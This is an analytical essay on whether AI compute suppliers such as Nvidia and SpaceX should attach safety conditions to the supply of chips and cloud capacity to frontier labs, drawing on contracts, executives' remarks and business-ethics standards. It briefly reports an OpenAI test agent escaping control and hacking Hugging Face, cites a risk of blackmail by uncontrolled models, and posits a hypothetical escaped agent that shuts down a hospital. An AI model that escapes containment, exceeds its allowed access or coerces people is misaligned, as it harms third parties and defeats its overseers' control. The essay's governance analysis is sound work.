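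Nvidia has used those licences to restrict customers when it had a commercial reason. Since late 2017 the licence for the software that runs its GeForce gaming cards has barred most use in data centres, which steers large customers towards more expensive chips. Nvidia has also set a condition on safety practices in its Open Model License. As the licence stood in 2025, a user who disabled a safety guardrail in one of Nvidia's own AI models lost the right to use the model, unless they replaced the guardrail with a substantially similar one. As with AWS and Microsoft, the condition applies to the supplier's own model, and Nvidia sets no similar condition on its chips.

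Nvidia does vet the buyers of its chips, but for a different purpose. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to smartmania.cz's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*. More than half of its existing customers in the region reportedly failed the first round, most of them smaller firms that rent out AI chips. They could change their arrangements and apply again. The report relied on three anonymous sources, and Reuters could not confirm it at the time, so the details are uncertain.

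The list is meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a supplier whose chips turn up there risks penalties. Nvidia is therefore checking who the buyer is and where the chips will go. A lab's safety practices would presumably not affect the result, so a careless lab in Tokyo with clean ownership records would pass.

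Export law also explains why Nvidia refuses to service smuggled hardware. After the company's annual meeting in June 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang told shareholders that anyone who built a data centre from smuggled Nvidia systems would get no support or repairs. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports his remarks along with several smuggling cases. In the largest of these, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a front company. He pleaded not guilty.

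Refusing repairs may be less crippling than Huang suggested. The same article reports that the crackdown on smuggling had pushed the price of one type of Nvidia server in China to about a million dollars, nearly double the US list price. Buyers would hardly pay that much for machines they expected to fail. Withholding support makes diverted chips more expensive and less dependable, but a lab with good engineers could still run them for quite a while. A chip supplier that used the same threat to enforce a safety condition should expect about the same effect.

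The table sorts these terms by what they cover. None of them covers how a lab manages catastrophic risk, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights or decides when to halt.

| Term | What the customer must do or avoid | Where it applies | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud acceptable use policies | No crime, malware or attacks on other systems | All of the provider's cloud services | Use |
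| Google's rule on high risk activities | No uses where the service could cause death, injury or damage | Google Cloud | Use |
| AWS's policy on AI services | Assess risks, test and keep human oversight for consequential decisions | AWS's own AI services | Practice |
| Microsoft's rules for applications built on hosted models | Test the application, control inputs and outputs, take reports from users | Models that Microsoft hosts | Practice |
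| Nvidia's GeForce software licence | No use in data centres, with few exceptions | Gaming cards | Use |
| Nvidia's Open Model License (2025) | Keep the safety guardrails or replace them | Nvidia's own models | Practice |
| Nvidia's approved-buyer list | Satisfy Nvidia that the chips will not go to China | Three Asian countries | Identity and re-transfer |

### Musk's conditions for Colossus 1

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI, leased the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic said it would use its full capacity of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

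Anthropic and SpaceX both had strong commercial reasons for the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of about eighty-fold. It had begun limiting how much customers could use its models. SpaceX had spare capacity because xAI had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, and Grok's users never filled it. SpaceX was also about to go public and needed to show investors a large customer.

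Musk gave a different sort of reason for the lease. In February he had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". In May, in posts that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, he wrote that he had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior people at Anthropic to understand what they do to make sure that Claude, the company's model, is good for humanity. He came away impressed, and after that he was "ok leasing Colossus 1". He then stated a general policy. SpaceX would provide compute to "AI companies that are taking the right steps" to ensure that their AI is good for humanity, and reserved the right to take the compute back if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

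This is about as explicit as any large compute supplier has been about making supply depend on a customer's safety. Musk's "right steps" would amount to a practice condition, because they concern how the lab works, and he says he checked before agreeing to the lease. But he did not list the steps, so another lab that wanted SpaceX's chips could not know what to do, and Anthropic could not know what it must keep doing. The part about harm concerns results. Read literally, it would let SpaceX act on harm that Claude caused on Amazon's machines, or on harm that Anthropic had taken every reasonable precaution to avoid. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

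Nobody outside the two companies has confirmed that the contract contains any such right. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that the formal press release did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract included it.

The contract is hard to check partly because SpaceX argued that it did not have to file it. US securities rules require a company that sells shares to file any contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". On 29 May the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked about the Anthropic agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the reply that SpaceX's lawyers sent on 1 June. SpaceX argued that it did not depend on the agreements because it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models, and because either party could leave on 90 days' notice. That argument now looks weaker,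 because an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

The public record therefore consists of summaries in each company's securities filings. SpaceX described the agreements in its May prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) and added the initial three-month period in the final version in June. Anthropic gave its own account in October, after the two companies had signed further agreements and amended the earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes that filing's passage on price.

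| | SpaceX's account, May and June 2026 | Anthropic's account, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.25 billion a month, less in May and June | About $3.1 billion a month once all capacity arrives, expected in December |
| Total over the full term | Roughly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Full term | To May 2029 | Into 2029 |
| When either side may first give notice | After three months | After initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
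| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Musk called the original deal a 180-day lease, and Barchart complained in *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) that investors could not have known this from the prospectus. His figure fits fairly well with three months plus 90 days' notice, which comes to about 180 days.

Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point". So the exit right, the one term that could in practice take Anthropic's compute away, exists because SpaceX wanted flexibility over its capacity. Such exit rights have since become normal for SpaceX's cloud customers. In October the company described its cloud contracts as typically lasting three years, with either party free to end them on 90 days' notice.

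Once both initial periods have ended, this right means SpaceX will not legally need a safety reason to leave. If Musk concludes in April 2027 that Claude is harming humanity, SpaceX can give notice, and Anthropic could not go to court to argue that Claude is harmless. SpaceX could also leave because it wanted the chips for Grok, and tell the public that safety was the reason.

Neither side can give notice under the first agreement before January 2027, or under the second before March. Before those dates, SpaceX could take its machines back over safety only by relying on the reclaim right, if it exists, or on some other breach of contract.

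A supplier that wanted to stop harm would need the power to suspend service at once, which the notice clause doesn't give it. Infobae estimates that if SpaceX gave notice on the day each initial period ended, the agreements would end around late April and late June 2027. A model doing serious damage could keep running in Memphis during the three-month notice period.

The notice clause also does not require Anthropic to do anything in particular. SpaceX could threaten to leave unless Anthropic tested its models more thoroughly, but Anthropic could also give notice and move its work elsewhere once it found other capacity. Neither has done so. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X in November, the deal would not last past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the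 opposite.

The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg in May that he gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He was less worried about any particular provision than about Musk, who "can change his mind". That seems right. Anthropic's supply from SpaceX depends on what Musk thinks of Anthropic and on what SpaceX needs its chips for. With a written safety condition, Anthropic would at least have known which of its own actions could lead it to lose the chips.

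### What Jensen Huang said in September and October

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is a critic of the labs' warnings, which he discussed with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in September 2026. He said that if the labs really meant that they had no way to contain their experiments and that a model under test would get out and damage the world, then "we have to shut the labs down". The context, quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026), softens the remark considerably. Huang described the labs as companies "with agency" that could decline to launch an unsafe product, and said that governments should apply the laws they already had. He talked about civil and criminal liability and did not, in those remarks, offer to stop selling chips.

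On 14 October, in London, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Nvidia's CEO whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he answered. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, also gives his qualifications. He said that Nvidia would talk to the customer first, that it does not run other people's companies, and that there is a limit to how far it judges their use of its technology, which is general-purpose. He also said that the present level of concern was not warranted and that some of it was "self-imposed".

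Talking to the lab first is the most sensible of these qualifications, and the chemical industry's stewardship code also starts with a conversation. A supplier that cut off a lab without warning would probably do more harm than good, since the lab would have no chance to fix the problem.

The point about general-purpose technology is weaker than it sounds. Chlorine is also general-purpose. It disinfects drinking water, goes into plastics and has been used as a weapon, but a chemical company can still notice that a customer's hoses are cracked. Huang could fairly say that Nvidia sees much less of its customers' work than a chlorine supplier does, because Nvidia usually isn't there when the chips are running.

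His word "hypothetical" is harder to accept, because OpenAI, which runs on Nvidia's chips, had already lost control of a system under test. In July, one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that Nvidia has since bought. There are no reports that Nvidia limited OpenAI's supply as a result. Huang may have thought that OpenAI had dealt with the problem, or that one incident does not make a developer irresponsible, and either view would be defensible. But he gave no criteria, so an outsider cannot tell what would count as irresponsible. Nvidia also does not appear to have followed the interview with a written policy or a new term in its licences.

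Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, points out that Nvidia already screens customers through the approved-buyer list in Asia. If the reports about the list are accurate, Nvidia can vet buyers individually and will turn away a large share of them when it has reason to. Export law gave it a reason and a fairly clear test, which was whether the chips would end up in China. Neither exists yet for unsafe AI. Nvidia would have to write the test itself, and would lose sales each time a customer failed.

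Huang's own remedy is for the industry to speed up work on containment and monitoring technology. Nvidia is donating computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on AI safety. It also sells products in this market, and in late September it introduced the Open Agent Safety Platform. According to smartmania.cz, the platform's two main parts are OpenShell, open-source software that limits what an AI agent can do, and Sentry, a design for a monitor that runs on a separate Nvidia chip. Nvidia says that when an agent crosses those limits, Sentry can isolate it within milliseconds.

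Nvidia could require any lab that tests agents on its newest systems to run a monitor at least as good as this one, as a condition of supply. That would be a safety condition, and easier to define than "unsafe AI". The condition would also help Nvidia sell more chips, so customers would have some reason to ask whose interests it served.

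## The argument for safety conditions, and whether suppliers have the leverage

Jensen Huang and Elon Musk have each said they would stop supplying a dangerous lab, but neither has explained why a supplier owes this to anyone. The case for writing safety conditions into supply contracts rests on four premises.

1. Involvement: compute suppliers knowingly provide an essential input to work that may impose a catastrophic risk on third parties.
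2. Duty: whoever knowingly provides such an input should reduce the risk where the cost of doing so is reasonable.
3. Effect: making safety a condition of supply would reduce the risk.
4. Cost: the cost to the supplier is reasonable, and neither the lab's rights nor the law forbids the condition.

If all four hold, suppliers should attach safety conditions or do something else that reduces the risk at least as much. Nvidia might say that its gift of computing time to British safety researchers reduces the risk that much. It would then have to show that the gift changes what labs do before their next release, which a condition does directly.

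The next sections cover four objections, each to one of these premises. The paternalism and antitrust objections are to Cost. The first is that a supplier has no right to run its customer's business, and the second is that competition law may forbid the condition. The competence and verification objections are to Effect, because a supplier that can't recognise good safety work, or can't check whether a lab is doing it, won't make anyone safer. For any of these objections to matter, selling compute has to involve the supplier in what the lab does with it, and suppliers need enough leverage to change what labs do.

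### Whether compute is like electricity

The strongest reason to deny Involvement is that compute is general-purpose. The chips that train frontier models also simulate molecules and fluid flow. When Patel pressed Huang on whether chips that can run a hacking model enable a kind of weapon, Huang said that one "might as well say it to electricity". They were arguing about sales to China, but the point applies equally to a lab in San Francisco. People generally don't blame a power company for an explosion at a fireworks factory that it supplies on the same terms as a bakery.

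Huang also argued that Anthropic had used a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity to train Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first withheld it from the public. If he is right, no particular supplier's chips were essential to training it.

But a supplier that signs a contract worth billions with a lab knows its customer. Amazon, for example, knows roughly what Anthropic uses the machines for. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and the rest on serving customers. Most of the computing power its suppliers provide therefore goes into making and studying models.

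Nvidia's work, as Huang describes it, doesn't sound much like a power company's either. He told Patel that the number of engineers Nvidia has assigned to AI labs is "insane", and that they often make a lab's model run two or three times as fast. Nvidia also invests in the labs, tells American labs about its new products first, and gives them the first chance to buy.

The suppliers have also been warned about the danger, though they may think it far-fetched. Several invested in Anthropic when it listed, and its draft prospectus included blackmail by uncontrolled models among the risks, according to a Wall Street Journal account that thezvi quotes.

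Even power companies set some conditions on their customers' practices. They commonly refuse to connect a building until somebody has inspected its wiring. But this requirement covers only the danger that the current itself creates, so it is much narrower than a duty to test models.

The reply is strongest for a cloud provider or leasing company that serves one large lab. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers Google's TPUs harder to lease to somebody else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. A company that buys TPUs to lease to Anthropic can hardly call them general-purpose. The reply is weaker for Nvidia. Patel said 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from the five biggest cloud companies, and Huang answered that most of that hardware serves the clouds' outside customers.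 There are often two contracts between Nvidia and whoever is training a model, even if Nvidia's engineers work with them directly. The reply is weakest for a small firm that rents out a few chips by the hour, which has the best claim to be like a power company.

A supplier could also consistently reject Involvement by denying that AI poses any catastrophic risk, but few suppliers seem to hold that view. Even Huang, who has criticized the labs' warnings, is helping to pay for safety research.

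### Where the duty comes from

Most people accept something like Duty in everyday cases. A chemical company that sees cracked hoses at a customer's plant ought to do something about them, even though the customer owns them. International business standards include a procedure based on this intuition.

The best known are the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They distinguish between a company that causes a harm, one that contributes to it, and one whose products are "directly linked" to it through a business relationship. Under Principle 13, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reprints, a company should try to prevent harm directly linked to its products even if it did not contribute to that harm. If Calder's agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital, Calder would have caused the harm, and Northfield, whose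 machines ran the agent, would be at least directly linked to it.

Northfield's response should then depend on its leverage, which the commentary on Principle 19 defines as the ability "to effect change in the wrongful practices" of whoever causes the harm. A company with leverage should use it, and one without should try to gain some, for example by offering the other side training or incentives, or by working with others. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm this might cause. The chemical makers' stewardship code sets out much the same steps.

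Several other parts of the Principles favour conditions on frontier labs in particular:

- Companies should judge severity by a harm's scale, its scope and whether anyone could put it right, and should deal with the most severe or irreversible harms first. A catastrophe would rank at the top on every count.
- They should start early, since the way they structure a contract can already raise or lower the risk.
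- They should keep checking for as long as the relationship lasts.
- A company with too many business partners to check may concentrate on the riskiest. A large cloud provider has a huge number of customers, but only a few of them are frontier labs.

The commentary makes some allowance for a relationship that is "crucial" to the company, and its example is a supplier of an essential product or service that the company can't get elsewhere. A cloud provider that depends on one lab for its revenue would not obviously qualify, because the lab is a customer. Even in a crucial relationship, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company has to see change.

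The Principles fit AI imperfectly. They are not binding, and their definition of leverage refers to wrongful practices. It is debatable whether skipping a test is wrongful if no law requires it. The legal standard for complicity is also far higher. It generally requires knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on a crime, and a lab that undertests its model has probably not committed a crime. The Principles therefore support a moral duty to use influence, but a supplier that ignored that duty would be unlikely to lose in court.

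The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has parallel standards for multinational companies. Its general due diligence guidance, OECD (2018), applies to companies of any size in any sector. According to a briefing by the campaign group Germanwatch, the guidance's main purpose is to prevent harm, including harm directly linked to a company's products. The commentary on the OECD's Guidelines, reproduced in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 23*, also addresses the worry that Duty relieves the lab of responsibility. It says responsibility should stay with the company that causes a harm and not shift to that company's business partner. The partner doesn't have to compensate the victims, but it should use its leverage, alone or with others.

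The OECD's 2023 update explicitly applies these standards to a company's customers, although people usually discuss them in terms of its suppliers, such as a clothing brand's factories. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* explains that companies should now look into the firms that buy or use their products, consider foreseeable misuse, and act "prior to and at the point of sale". These steps are close to setting a condition of supply.

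In 2026 the OECD applied the same approach to AI in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The law firm Freshfields divides the guidance's audience into three groups, one of which includes hardware manufacturers, cloud and compute providers, and investors. Nvidia and Amazon belong to this group both as suppliers to labs and as shareholders in them. But according to OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the final text leaves many of AI's risks unidentified. A compute supplier can learn from the guidance that it should use its leverage, but not what to ask a lab to do.

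### How concentrated supply is

A supplier has leverage if the lab would find it hard to do without what the supplier sells. Anthropic's prospectus shows in the most detail how a lab spreads its purchases. The table adds up the contracts that Tom's Hardware found in the October version, grouped by type of chip. The shares are rough because the amounts mix minimums, ceilings and estimates, and Anthropic has since enlarged some of the deals.

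| Chips | Suppliers named | Commitments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Google, Broadcom and other providers | $401–426 billion | Just over half |
| Nvidia's | SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | $251 billion | Just under a third |
| Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | Amazon | $110 billion | About 14% |
| AMD's | AMD | $20 billion or more | 2–3% |

Apart from Google, no single company accounts for much more than a fifth. Google might reach about a third if it provided all the TPU capacity that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031. Google also has more influence than its contracts alone give it, because it designs the chips that Broadcom's customers lease.

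Anthropic has worked to avoid depending too heavily on any one supplier. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, it wrote its own software to spread work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Huang told Patel that moving a model optimised for Nvidia onto other hardware takes a lot of work. That is true for most companies, but Anthropic has already done that work.

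OpenAI's supply looks more concentrated than Anthropic's. About 41% of its reported commitments to suppliers are to Oracle and 34% to Microsoft. Huang also described OpenAI's chips as "vastly Nvidia", although OpenAI has deals with AMD and plans for its own chip. If Huang is right, Nvidia has more leverage over OpenAI than any one supplier has over Anthropic.

### Long contracts

Labs are committed to their suppliers for years. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (a Reuters report) found that Anthropic could not cancel, or would have to pay for regardless of use, about 80% of the $518 billion buildout in a September draft of its prospectus. By early November the total had reached $895.4 billion. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) estimates that about $213.8 billion of this is cancellable or still subject to conditions, so roughly three-quarters is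 firm. Later in November the total rose to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

A lab that has to pay anyway can't credibly threaten to leave, but the contracts restrict the suppliers too. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. If Google or Amazon withheld capacity over a safety demand that wasn't in the contract, it might commit a serious breach and so free Anthropic from a commitment of more than $100 billion.

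So a supplier's best chance to set a safety condition is when a lab wants something new from it, which happens often. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026, and that it then signed about $245 billion of new minimums, including leases. thezvi expects Anthropic to need more compute. SpaceX will be able to reopen its terms at any time once its exit rights take effect in 2027.

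Between contract signings, a supplier has smaller forms of leverage, such as the queue for chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia serves orders first in, first out, but may move a customer back if its data centre isn't ready. Nvidia could decide that a data centre for testing AI agents isn't ready until it has a containment system. Being moved back in the queue is a much milder penalty than losing supply, so Nvidia would be more likely to impose it.

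Many suppliers also finance the labs, which gives them another source of leverage. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a credit line from Amazon to Anthropic becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Amazon could attach safety terms to the next loan, but Anthropic might not need it, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and then raised about $81 billion in its share offering. OpenAI, which hasn't yet gone public, may be easier to influence this way.

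### Suppliers that need the labs

Leverage also depends on how much the supplier needs the customer. SpaceX reportedly gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, Musk temporarily renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August, and a Morningstar analyst said renting out compute earned SpaceX substantially more than Grok did. Keeping his promise to take the compute back from a harmful lab would therefore cost Musk a great deal.

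He might not lose the money for long, though. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* quotes SpaceX's chief financial officer as saying that new capacity pays for itself in less than a year at current prices. With demand that strong, SpaceX could probably find another tenant.

Broadcom would find it harder to walk away. If Anthropic defaults on the leases that the banks and Blackstone are financing, Broadcom must cover the gap between 72.5% of the amount outstanding and whatever the equipment sells for. If Anthropic owed $50 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, for example, Broadcom would have to pay $16.25 billion. Anything that seriously damaged Anthropic's income, including a safety dispute, could force Broadcom to pay. The sale price might be low, since TPUs are hard to lease to anyone else.

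Google and Amazon need Anthropic for a different reason. It is clearly the customer that proves their chips, TPUs and Trainium, can replace Nvidia's. Huang, whose company competes with both chips, claimed that Anthropic accounts for "100%" of their growth. He must be exaggerating, since Google trains its own Gemini models on TPUs.

Suppliers still have leverage, but this dependence limits which threats a lab would believe. Amazon would be very unlikely to cut off a $110 billion customer over a late test report, but it might well delay the next batch of chips until the report arrived. Anthropic has warned investors that it could suffer if suppliers curtailed, repriced or ended its compute.

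### If another supplier would sell anyway

A common objection to asking a seller to refuse a customer is that another seller will supply them instead. There is good evidence for this in compute. SpaceX rents machines to Google and to Anthropic, a direct rival that SpaceX's own head of AI says the company is falling behind. If suppliers will serve their own competitors, a lab that leaves one supplier over a safety clause can probably find another.

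The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because what we do ourselves matters to us in a way that other people's actions don't. A supplier might refuse a reckless lab for the same reason. But the argument for safety conditions is about the risk to third parties, and refusing doesn't reduce that risk if the lab carries on elsewhere, so we have to consider what the lab does after it leaves.

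Whether the lab leaves depends largely on whether complying or moving would cost it more. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. This is an investment analyst's guess, made before the deal reached its present size, so the figure is probably higher today. If a testing clause cost Anthropic $200 million a year, the company would complain but comply. If the clause delayed an important release and cost Anthropic a quarter of its $17 billion third-quarter revenue, or about $4.2 billion, moving would cost about as much as staying.

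A simple calculation shows when a condition does more good than harm. Suppose that Calder's contract is up for renewal and that Northfield will renew only if Calder agrees to test its models. Calder complies with probability *p*, and the risk of severe harm from its models then falls by *r*. Otherwise it moves to a laxer supplier and the risk rises by *s*, perhaps because the new supplier never asks questions or is slow to shut down an escaped agent. The expected fall in risk is

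*pr* − (1 − *p*)*s*

which is positive when *p* is greater than *s*/(*r* + *s*).

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *r* is 10% and *s* is 5%, where both percentages are relative to the present level of risk. The chance that Calder complies lowers expected risk by 0.6 × 10% = 6%, and the chance that it moves raises expected risk by 0.4 × 5% = 2%, so the net fall is 4%. The break-even value of *p* is 5/(10 + 5), or one third. Above that, Northfield's condition would reduce risk on average, even if Calder were more likely to leave than to comply.

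The result depends heavily on the invented numbers:

| Case | *p* | *r* | *s* | Expected change in risk | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 10% | 5% | Falls by 4% | 33% |
| Calder has almost nowhere else to go | 0.9 | 10% | 5% | Falls by 8.5% | 33% |
| The clause achieves little | 0.6 | 2% | 5% | Rises by 0.8% | 71% |
| Every other supplier is as strict as Northfield | 0.6 | 10% | 0% | Falls by 6% | 0% |

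The third case is worrying because a clause that asks for paperwork and annoys the lab can make things worse if the lab leaves over it. In practice such a clause would be easy to satisfy, so *p* would be higher than 0.6, but a supplier should still ask only for things that matter. The last case shows why suppliers might want to act together, which raises the antitrust problem.

The calculation also assumes that Calder either stays with Northfield or leaves, but a lab with several suppliers can split its work between them. Northfield's testing clause covers models that Calder trains on Northfield's cluster, so Calder could train its riskiest models on another supplier's machines and use Northfield's only to serve customers. It would keep the contract, obey the clause and avoid the tests. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover all of Calder's models wherever it trained them, and Northfield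 would then need to know about work on machines it doesn't run.

### Scarcity

Compute is scarce now, which makes it much harder for a lab to switch suppliers. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more demand than its compute could serve. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which usually costs more per unit. This helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In November Musk mentioned that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, more than thirty times what it first rented in Memphis, although there is no contract. A lab already buying all the compute it can get can't easily turn down a supplier because of a testing clause.

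Scarcity also makes the supplier's threat more believable, because the supplier can rent the machines to somebody else. If Northfield refuses Calder, the risk probably falls when the chips go to a drug company, but it just moves to another lab when they go to a frontier lab that does no better testing. Northfield would therefore need to apply the same condition to every frontier lab it serves.

Labs might prefer safety conditions that apply to all of them. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) explains that Anthropic won't slow down alone because it could lose customers, researchers and influence while its rivals carried on at the same speed. A supplier with several frontier labs as customers could reduce this disadvantage by holding them all to the same terms. Amazon and Microsoft supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia supplies nearly every lab.

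Supply conditions work better for requiring safety tests than for halting training. Tech Times also notes that a slowdown would disrupt loan repayments and chip orders because of long leases and debts. A supplier that enforced a rule to stop training could cut its own income and perhaps its lenders'.

The shortage may not last. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, though he thought energy would take longer. If he is right, suppliers have more leverage now than they will have in 2029. A condition they write into a seven- or ten-year contract today would still apply after the shortage ended.

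### Labs with their own compute

Supply conditions can affect a lab only through what it buys, and some developers buy much less than others. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres. SpaceXAI has its own Nvidia chips to train Grok. Neither needs a cloud contract for this, so a safety clause in a cloud contract would not affect them.

A chip supplier has somewhat more reach than a cloud provider. Nvidia could refuse SpaceXAI's next order, but it has little leverage over Google's Gemini. Google isn't entirely self-sufficient. It has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity until June 2029, but it could presumably keep training without that capacity.

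If only cloud providers set conditions, the conditions would fall mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their compute, and miss some of their strongest competitors. Suppose a clause delays a lab's new model by two months, and its customers switch to a rival that owns its chips and tests less. Total risk may then go up even though the lab complied.

Conditions would also give labs another reason to get their own compute. Anthropic already leases chips directly, partly to depend less on suppliers that compete with it, and it says money from its share offering could give it more freedom in choosing equipment. OpenAI is developing its own chip. Stronger pressure from cloud providers would make these plans more attractive, though a lab that started building today would wait years for most of the capacity.

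TSMC is the supplier that could reach nearly all of the labs, because it makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Huang said that Nvidia has no legal contract with TSMC after almost 30 years of business, so a written safety condition would be a big change in their relationship. TSMC is also much further from the labs than a cloud provider is. It makes chips to other companies' designs and has little reason to know which lab will use them, so Involvement is harder to establish for TSMC than for Amazon, even though TSMC now owns shares in Anthropic.

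## Paternalism and the private power of suppliers

A supplier with enough leverage to change how a lab works may still have no right to use it. The lab can object that its safety practices are its own business, and people often call such interference paternalistic. Jensen Huang made a version of this objection when he said that Nvidia does not run other people's companies. If the objection is sound, a safety condition wrongs the lab even if it makes everyone else safer.

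### Whose good the condition serves

Philosophers define paternalism more narrowly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that someone acts paternalistically towards another person if he interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because he thinks it will make that person better off. A helmet law is paternalistic if lawmakers passed it purely to protect motorcyclists from their own choices. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a slightly wider definition that also covers indifference to the person's values, but it too requires that the interference be for that person's own good.

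Suppose Northfield, the imaginary cloud provider, puts two clauses in its contract with Calder. The backup clause requires Calder to keep a second copy of its models and data in another building, so that a fire wouldn't destroy years of its work. The testing clause requires Calder, before deploying a model, to check whether it can carry out cyberattacks.

| Dworkin's test | Backup clause | Testing clause |
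|---|---|---|
| Does Northfield interfere with Calder's liberty? | Yes, mildly: Calder must pay for storage it might not want | Yes: Calder can't release a model whenever it likes |
| Does Northfield act without Calder's consent? | Only if Calder had no real choice about signing | Only if Calder had no real choice about signing |
| Is Calder's own good the only reason? | Possibly, since the loss would be Calder's | No, the clause protects hospitals, banks and other outsiders |

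The testing clause isn't paternalistic because it doesn't meet the last condition. Dworkin contrasts paternalism with a rule that stops manufacturers from polluting the air, where the people breathing the air are not the manufacturers and never agreed to the pollution.

Even the backup clause is a doubtful case of paternalism. Northfield, like any creditor, would probably want it because a customer that has lost all its models can't pay the rent. Grill (2018) points out in *Paternalism by and towards Groups* that affecting someone for purely self-interested reasons isn't paternalism.

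Northfield's reasons may also be mixed. An escaped agent that shut down a hospital could bankrupt Calder as well as hurt patients, and some of Northfield's directors might vote for the testing clause partly to save a customer they like. Grill describes several ways to classify such cases. Some philosophers call an action paternalistic only if benevolence is the sole reason for it, others if it is the main reason, and others if it plays any part. On a further proposal, the classification depends on whether the action would still be justified without the benevolent reason. The testing clause would still be justified, because the danger to patients is reason enough. It therefore counts as paternalistic only on the view that benevolence need only play some part.

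One kind of clause does count as paternalistic under Dworkin's definition. Calder might sell an AI investment adviser that takes wild risks to adults who have read the warnings and want it anyway. If Northfield banned the product to protect those customers, the ban would be what Dworkin calls "impure" paternalism, because it would also restrict someone it isn't meant to protect, here Calder. A supplier can avoid this by limiting its conditions to preventing severe harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

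### Who gets to set the rule

Calder's lawyers could accept all of this and still object. Public safety may justify somebody in making Calder test its models, but it doesn't follow that Northfield should be the one to do it. A court can take away a dangerous driver's licence. It would be troubling if the only petrol station in town began to decide who drove well enough to get fuel, even if its owner was a good judge of driving, because nobody elected him and the drivers can't vote him out.

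The complaint is about power, and it gets stronger as the supplier's leverage grows. Calder can buy compute elsewhere if a small provider insists on safety tests. If Nvidia insisted on the same tests, its terms would work almost like a law.

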